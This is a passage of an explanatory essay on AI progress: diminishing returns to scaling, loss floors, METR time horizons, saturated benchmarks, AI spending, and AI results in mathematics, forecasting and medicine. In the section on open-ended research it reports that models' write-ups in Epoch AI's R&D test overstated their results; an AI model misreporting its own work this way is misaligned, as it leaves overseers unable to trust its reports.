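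Ord doesn't conclude that the companies were foolish to pay for this. They could multiply their spending by thousands, and a slightly more accurate model can be worth far more money. But they can't keep multiplying it indefinitely. He told 80,000 Hours that the industry had managed one halving of the error, that the next would take another million-fold increase, and that the one after that would probably be "game over".

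### What is a lower loss worth?

The same million-fold increase in computing power looks much better when measured by the probability a model gives the right token. That probability is typically about 1 in 400 (e⁻⁶) at a loss of 6 and about 1 in 20 at a loss of 3. It rises twentyfold while accuracy as Ord measures it doubles, but neither number measures what the model can do.

Text also has an irreducible error, since nobody can be certain what will follow "I really like". In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki says that the lowest possible loss on this code is above zero but that nobody knows what it is.

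That makes the figures hard to interpret. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the avoidable loss (0.15 of 0.31). If the floor is 0.2, the same drop removed about a fifth. A floor can also make a loss curve flatten while the avoidable part of the loss is still shrinking at a steady rate. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, which Ord mentions, the loss fell more slowly than a simple power law predicts. He reads this as even worse scaling, but a floor would bend the curve in the same way.

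Pachocki expects that as loss approaches its floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. This is plausible, because the last avoidable errors are probably the ones that take the most understanding to fix. But his view is also hard to refute, since he could count a tiny reduction in loss as a large gain in intelligence.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

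By 2024, AI companies were using computing power in two other ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems after its initial training and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other was letting models reason at length before answering, which raises the cost of each use.

Ord sees diminishing returns from both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics contest for school students. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with more reinforcement learning and with more reasoning, but the horizontal axes, which showed computing power, were logarithmic. If accuracy rises 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power, going from 40% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much. *The Scaling Series Discussion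 Thread*, which lists Ord's later essays, warns that charts of this type can be highly misleading.

He has also argued that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each unit of computing power. Next-token training corrects the model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning on a long problem, the model may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. As an example of expensive reasoning, he described on 80,000 Hours a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do and an online worker would solve for less than $5. Running a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on it cost far more.

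These methods still improved capability a great deal, though the gains barely showed in the models' loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the published losses of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that over most of that period, the length of software task that OpenAI's models could complete half the time rose from under 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 214 minutes (GPT-5).

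The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, because OpenAI had little test data.

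### Small gains in reliability, much longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reply to the pessimists by asking how many steps in a row a model can get right. If each step succeeds with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. The number of steps a model completes half the time is therefore:

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 or 0.99 gives the length for a stricter standard.

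| Success on each step | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When an AI system's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a single-step test improves by less than one point, which looks like a plateau. But the same improvement lets it handle tasks ten times as long.

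The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the main problem with these systems is reliability (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*). The last column of the table supports his point, since a model that gets through 693 steps half the time can be trusted with only about 10. But cutting the error rate tenfold raises the number of steps in that column by the same factor as in the others.

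More seriously, the formula leaves out how much computing power the extra reliability takes. When errors are rare, the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length means halving the error rate. If errors on each step fell as slowly as the loss does in the 2020 formula, every doubling would take a million times as much computing power. Task lengths have doubled many times with far smaller increases. So either errors on individual steps fall much faster than the loss, or models have become better at long tasks in ways that the formula doesn't capture.

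The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that one mistake ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Under the formula, a model that is right 99% of the time should take 69 turns to fall to 50% accuracy, but even the best model fell below 50% within 15 turns.

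One reason is that the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. The researchers showed this by planting wrong answers in the record of previous turns, and using a larger model didn't fix the problem. A model with a constant 1% error rate has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. If its error rate starts at 1% but rises by 0.05 percentage points with each step, that falls to about 36 steps. If the rate stays at 1% and the model catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1% and the figure rises to about 693.

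In models that reasoned before answering, earlier mistakes didn't make later ones more likely. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, carried out 432. In each of the two families of models that didn't reason first, larger models completed more steps and the gains didn't seem to shrink, though neither family had more than four sizes.

On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model that fails the same task every time probably lacks an ability the task requires, so reducing accumulated slips wouldn't help.

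### How fast are tasks getting longer?

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, a method its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They pay professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of the successful attempts. An AI model then tries each task several times. The researchers fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

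From 2019 to early 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several capability measures sped up around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

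The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. A pseudonymous analyst reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really took people twice as long, for example, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

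The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

Time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting METR's type of curve to those four figures gives a time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. This rough estimate is consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The doubling is still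 faster than the benchmark trend METR reported in early 2025.

### When a test fills up

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points on that version, however much better it is.

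Steady progress will look like a plateau on any test with a maximum score. Suppose the odds that a model solves a typical problem rise twentyfold with each generation:

| Generation | Odds of solving a problem | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 45 points |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95.2% | 45 points |
| 4 | 400 to 1 | 99.8% | 5 points |

The fourth generation improved by the same factor as the others. Harder problems would make its progress visible again, but they would not do the same for a forecasting score limited by chance.

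METR's tests have also been getting too easy for the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model's success drops to 50%, the researchers need tasks that it often fails. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

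Marcus points out that the same tasks would leave models plenty of room to improve if METR demanded 80% or 95% success. METR publishes time horizons at 80%, and their trend is very similar to the one at 50%. METR says that estimating horizons at 99% would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

METR has added longer tasks to address this, but timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a full working week. Much long work is also open-ended, with no answer that a program can check, so people have to judge the results. METR's November update includes some open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

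### Progress per year and progress per chip

Time horizons show how much AI improves in a year. Ord accepts that yearly progress has been impressive, but his complaint is about how much AI improves for a given amount of computing power. The two can differ as long as companies keep using more computing power and finding better algorithms.

Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading models was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms each year cut the amount needed for the same result to a third. Together, these multiply "effective" computing power by 4 × 3 = 12 each year. The table shows the yearly fall in loss under the 2020 formula.

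| Growth in computing power | Gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 11.7% |
| 4 times | 10 times | 16.8% |
| None | 3 times | 5.3% |
| None | None | 0% |

The exponent is 0.05 in every row, so the returns to effective computing power never change. Someone who saw only the last column would think that AI was accelerating in the second row and reaching a limit in the fourth. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) similarly argues that the practical burden of diminishing returns depends on both the exponent and how efficiently developers turn physical computing into useful training.

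Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the loss started at 0.9 and the 2020 exponent applied to OpenAI's code, effective computing power would need to grow only 1.6-fold a year to produce the first rate and about 45-fold a year to produce the second. The true exponent for this code may be quite different, but the contrast gives an idea of how abrupt the change was.

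OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI helping with the work. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI now gets more capability from each unit of computing power or just used many more units.

The evidence from Anthropic is just as hard to check. METR studied the company from the inside and concluded that its AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up and saw no strong diminishing returns. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration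 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What the progress costs

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, up to $740 billion, is around 80% more than the roughly $410 billion the four companies spent in 2025. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and many of the new chips will serve existing users rather than train new models.

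Growth like this can't last long. Three more years of it would bring the four companies' spending to about $4.3 trillion a year, roughly a seventh of what the US economy now produces. Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they bring in.

The cost of using AI is rising too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. If the cost of each task rises faster than the length of the tasks, the newest systems will become less competitive with human workers even as their time horizons grow. We can't tell from OpenAI's figure whether this is happening, because its researchers may be giving agents more tasks rather than paying more for each one.

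### What a real slowdown would look like

Returns to scaling have always diminished, so smaller gains per dollar are expected. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, suggests that people who claim diminishing returns should mean that results are worse than the known power law predicts. Under the 2020 formula, training a model with 70 times as much effective computing power should lower its loss by 19%. A drop of only 8%, measured on the same test text split into the same tokens, would be a real shortfall.

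It could still be the floor, though, so one would also want to see the model perform worse than expected on long tasks. The clearest sign would be the doubling time for time horizons lengthening from 3.6 months to, say, eight on tasks that models still often fail, while computing power kept growing at the old rate. In the public data up to December 2026, both OpenAI's loss and METR's time horizons have moved the other way. Some observers had expected horizons to grow more slowly once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer multiply it cheaply, but that slowdown hasn't appeared yet either.

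Progress could slow for financial reasons even if each chip stayed as useful as before. If investors stopped paying for growth and companies trained every new model with the same amount of computing power, better algorithms alone would multiply effective computing power by 3 a year instead of 12. That is about 44% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale.

None of these signs would give much warning. METR fits an exponential curve to its time horizons, rather than an S-shaped one that levels off, because it has seen no evidence of slowing. But the first half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

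## Where has AI left human experts far behind, and where has it not?

AI progress has been very uneven. In autumn 2026 an AI model helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, while the best AI forecasters only matched a team of ten people. Much of the difference depends on how much chance affects the result, how quickly someone can check an answer, and how much slowness or limited memory holds people back.

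| Task | Role of chance | Checking an answer | Do speed and memory hold people back? | Best AI against best people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Almost none | One game | Very much | Far ahead |
| Mathematical proof | None | A day, even for a huge proof | Very much | Ahead on many open problems |
| Persuasion by text | Some | Minutes | Yes, mostly typing speed | Ahead |
| Forecasts over a few months | Large | Months | Partly | About level |
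| Open-ended AI research | Some | Slow, and takes expert judges | Partly | Mixed |

These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Persuasion helps a little in separating them, because AI won there even though chance plays some part in whether a person changes their mind, and its lead over coached debaters vanished when researchers slowed it to human speed. Forecasting is harder to interpret because chance limits the scores and checking is slow, and either could explain the tie between people and AI. A model in training can attempt a proof thousands of times and learn from each result, but it can't learn from a forecast of next year's elections until they happen.

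### From chess to the Riemann hypothesis

In chess, the computers' lead has grown enormously since Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single point in 1997. The best programs now have ratings above 3,600, while the highest any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. A player rated *d* points below an opponent expects to score this many points per game, counting a draw as half:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

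A gap of 720 rating points gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.016 per game, equivalent to about three draws and no wins in 100 games. This figure is approximate because programs and people have separate rating lists.

Mathematicians can now check proofs almost as mechanically as chess moves by writing each step in Lean, a programming language, and having software confirm that it follows from the steps before. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Their position determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any given number. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof's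 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day with several independent checking programs.

AI made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis before proving it in November. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude failed to prove it in the summer, three months earlier, but raised the share of zeros that must lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that he had never expected to see even that in his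 lifetime. A pass-or-fail test would have given AI zero until November and then full marks, without showing this earlier progress.

Experts had expected to wait much longer. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the Riemann hypothesis will be weaker evidence that AI can do what people can't. People would still find it hard to match the number of other results AI has produced, since OpenAI alone released 706 significant ones on a single day in October.

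### A limit that experts had put in the wrong place

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers constantly multiply matrices, for example to draw graphics or train AI models. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices with the method taught in schools takes n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each entry takes n multiplications.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large grid can be split into a 2-by-2 grid of blocks, and each block can be split the same way, so the saving repeats at every level. Grids with 1,024 rows have ten levels. For that size, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives about 1.07 billion multiplications for the school method and about 282 million (7¹⁰) for Strassen's.

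Doubling the size of the grid multiplies the work by 8 with the school method and by 7 with Strassen's. Mathematicians express this growth as an exponent. For a grid of size n, the work grows as n³ with the first method and as n^2.807 with the second. They wanted to know how low the exponent could go.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 8 times |
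| 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.371 | Best method by 2024 | 5.2 times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's model, October 2026 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | The limit many researchers expected | 4 times |

The exponent of matrix multiplication can't be below 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries and any method has to write them all down. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that, it claims, shows the exponent is exactly 9/4 (2.25).

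Many experts were surprised because they had guessed wrong, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more shocked that anyone could prove a value above 2 at all (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Proving that no lower exponent is achievable requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas proving that an exponent is achievable requires only one method that achieves it. After half a century, the best such lower bounds showed only that the work must be at least something like 2.5n², which still has an exponent of 2. Aaronson had never expected the problem to be much easier than P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

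The AI's proof works by contradiction. It shows that if some method had an exponent below 2.25, that method could be used to repeatedly shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that such a network can't get smaller than a certain size, so the method can't exist.

The history of the problem shows that slow progress does not always mean a limit is near. The best known exponent fell only from 2.376 in 1990 to about 2.371 in 2024, so 34 years of work had closed less than 5% of the distance to 2.25. An AI closed the rest by early October, and human researchers soon found their own proofs that 2.25 was achievable. People who had expected the exponent to reach 2 were also wrong, because they overestimated how much improvement was possible.

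None of this will make computers noticeably faster, because the exponent describes how the amount of work grows as grids become enormous. A method with a low exponent can still be slow at every size people use.

### Announced successes and set problems

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often AI fails. If a company tried its model on 10,000 open problems and solved 1% of them, it could announce 100 breakthroughs, but a mathematician who brought the model one problem would probably not get a solution.

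First Proof avoids this by choosing the problems beforehand. It uses questions that mathematicians have met and answered in their own research but not yet published, so a model can't look up the solutions. In June 2026 the best system solved six of ten. With so few problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, assuming they were a random sample of such questions. The system was also several months older than the models behind the November results, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. Still, First Proof is the better guide to whether AI can answer a particular question that a mathematician needs answered.

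In an earlier project, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have matched any one of the improvements after a few months of work. At three months each, though, all 23 would have taken one person almost six years.

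### Patience or insight?

That suggests AI's lead in mathematics comes largely from speed and memory. A result from an OpenAI model in May 2026 supports this. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points on a page can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one by using number theory that few people would think to apply to the problem.

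Thomas Bloom, one of nine outside mathematicians who wrote a companion paper, said that to find the AI's proof, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, try to extend his construction to more exotic number systems, and know a specialized branch of number theory well. Few people met all four conditions. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Bloom credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

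Scientific American is more dismissive of a later result from OpenAI's Astra model, whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine credits patience in assembling existing pieces rather than a profound intellectual leap. But much of human mathematics also combines existing ideas, and the connection between these still had to be found.

The Riemann hypothesis ought to be a harder case for this view. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no person yet fully understands the proof, so it is unclear whether it contains either.

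### Research without an answer key

In open-ended research, nobody can look up the answer, and people often disagree about what a good answer would be. The evidence comparing AI with human experts is thinner here, and it is mixed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers judged the results and rejected both. This shows that agents can fail at such work, but two questions are too few to show how often they do.

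Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave two models a scored task, which was to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they had already seen the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

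Epoch AI's comparison was demanding because it measured each model against a training method already known to work. Researchers propose many training methods, and most are soon forgotten, so a typical human researcher given the same task and budget might also have fallen far short.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and AI outperformed them. Claude Opus 5.5 or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent did the programming for both, so the test measured judgement rather than coding speed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments, so it needed about 43% as much for the same result.

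That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At this rate, AI would have matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before it reached 2.3 times their efficiency. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that did badly in Epoch AI's test, which may partly explain the contrast.

But the tests also measured different abilities. In *TasteVal*, the model started with a question somebody else had chosen and had to find an efficient way to answer it. In Epoch AI's test, models had to come up with an idea that worked. A researcher could be excellent at answering a given question efficiently but poor at coming up with ideas that work.

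### Is the chasm growing?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between easily checked and open-ended tasks. One reason to expect this gap is that a model can keep trying until an answer passes a program's check, but on open-ended tasks somebody has to choose among the attempts.

Suppose a model makes 500 independent attempts at a problem. In one case, a program checks with certainty whether each answer is correct. In the other, a reviewer accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then picks one of the accepted answers at random.

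| Chance that one attempt is right | Success with a perfect checker | Success with the reviewer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 5 points |
| 1% | 99% | 17% | 82 points |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 69% | 31 points |

At 1%, about 5 correct answers and 25 wrong ones get past the reviewer, so a random pick is right about one time in six. The model improves at the same underlying skill in both cases, but the gap first widens greatly and then narrows. A widening gap could therefore be temporary. Models often repeat the same mistake, so real attempts aren't independent and retrying helps less than the table suggests.

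The evidence that AI does worse on open-ended work than on checkable problems is stronger than the evidence that this gap is growing. Scores on checkable problems, such as those in FrontierMath, have risen sharply. Showing that open-ended work is falling further behind would require measuring it repeatedly too, and hardly any studies have done so. *TasteVal* did and found rapid improvement, but it reports a ratio of 2.3, so it must have some way of scoring results, and its tasks may not be open-ended enough to count.

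The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives a different reason to doubt how far AI's success in mathematics will carry over to other work. Skill at one task usually predicts a person's skill at similar tasks, but this is much less true of AI. Apple researchers found that several models did far worse on simple word problems when someone added an irrelevant detail, such as that some of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average. Those models are now old, but the essay also gives an example that doesn't depend on their age. A network that seemed good at recognizing skin cancer had partly learned to rely on rulers, which doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles before photographing them. A proof that passes Lean is correct however the model found it, but a diagnosis that depends on a ruler can fail when the photograph doesn't include one.

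### Does a person still add anything?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, all from before mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on recognizing fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI seemed to know when to ignore it, while those who were worse overruled it when they shouldn't have.

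Some arithmetic shows why a weaker partner can do harm. Suppose an AI's probabilities are typically off by *a* and a person's by *h*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. If the final forecast gives the person a weight of *w*, the expected squared error it adds is:

(1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rah + w²h²

Giving the person's forecast a little weight reduces the added Brier score only if *r* is less than *a* ÷ *h*. If the AI is typically off by 5 percentage points and the person by 10, the person can help only if the correlation is below 0.5. Suppose it is 0.2. The best weight for the person is then one-seventh, which cuts the added Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.0023. A simple average of the two forecasts raises it to 0.0036. So the person knows something the AI doesn't, but a team that would weight the two forecasts equally would do better to use the AI's alone.

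In medicine, recent trials fit the same pattern. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with ordinary reference tools or with an AI that compared its opinion with theirs. Clinicians with ordinary tools scored 75%. Those who worked with the AI scored 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the teams was small enough to be due to chance. There was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's answers.

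Patients using a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Given the full descriptions, the language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. The people using the models often left out details the model needed, or missed the right suggestion when the model gave it. The models in that trial were old by 2026, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient hasn't mentioned.

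Forecasting is a more promising area for people to contribute, because the best people and the best AI are about equally accurate. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts helps whenever their errors differ even slightly. But trials so far have mostly tested whether AI helps ordinary forecasters. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), a trial with 991 people, found that consulting a language model made forecasts about a quarter more accurate than consulting a weaker model did. It didn't test whether the people improved on the AI.

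De Neufville now doubts that human judgement matters as much in forecasting as he once thought. He writes in Telling the Future that people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, while an AI can look up historical frequencies for almost every part of a question. He thinks AI needs judgement less than people do, though its judgement is still worse than theirs because they know from experience how things tend to go. He considers it an open question how much human supervision AI forecasters need.

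People have a different role in mathematics, since Lean can already check whether the answer is right. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude developed the arguments, which eventually went beyond the mathematics he fully understood. Nobody repeated the project without him, so how much his steering mattered is unknown.

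People can also notice which results are important. The OpenAI model's proof of the matrix result depended on how hard it is to check a list for duplicates. Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University saw while reading the paper that this step implied something researchers had sought since the early 1970s. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that the step showed the number of logic gates needed for the task must grow faster than the length of the list. OpenAI hadn't announced this as a discovery, and Zamir isn't sure that anyone there had noticed it. He told New Scientist that it might matter more than the matrix result, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).
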